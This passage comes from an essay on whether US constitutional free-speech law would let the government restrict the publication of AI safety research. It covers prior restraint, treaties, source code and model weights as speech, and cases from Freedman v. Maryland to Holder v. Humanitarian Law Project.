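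The government could also punish authors after publication. But a law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A safety exemption would help show that the ban was narrow. It might also weaken the government's case. If researchers could publish dangerous results as safety work, a judge could ask why the government needed to silence everyone else.

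In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set requirements for compulsory review before publication. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove that the film is unprotected. An international panel with no deadline would almost certainly not meet these requirements. A treaty would not solve the problem, because the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) held that a treaty can't override constitutional rights.

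Computer code is a more complicated case because it both expresses ideas and makes machines do things. Until 1996 the American government controlled the export of encryption software as if it were a weapon. In 1994 officials allowed the export of a book of printed encryption code but not a disk with the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, challenged the controls. A federal appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts settled the question.

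Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. By the same reasoning, a government could more easily restrict a working program for training a powerful model than an article explaining the method. Model weights may have even less protection, since people run them but don't read them for ideas.

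Other restrictions would be much easier to defend. The government can regulate large training runs because they are conduct, and it can require its own employees to submit their writing for review if they have agreed to it. The Supreme Court accepted such an agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), which concerned a former CIA officer's book. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court also upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as using international law. But it distinguished such training from independent speech, and a paper that anyone can read is closer to independent speech than to training a particular group.

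Legal protection would therefore vary across the six kinds of safety paper. An American court would be least likely to let the government suppress a theory of agents, which takes only thinking and writing. Researchers who needed a large training run to test a way of supervising stronger models could lose permission for the run and so have no results to publish.
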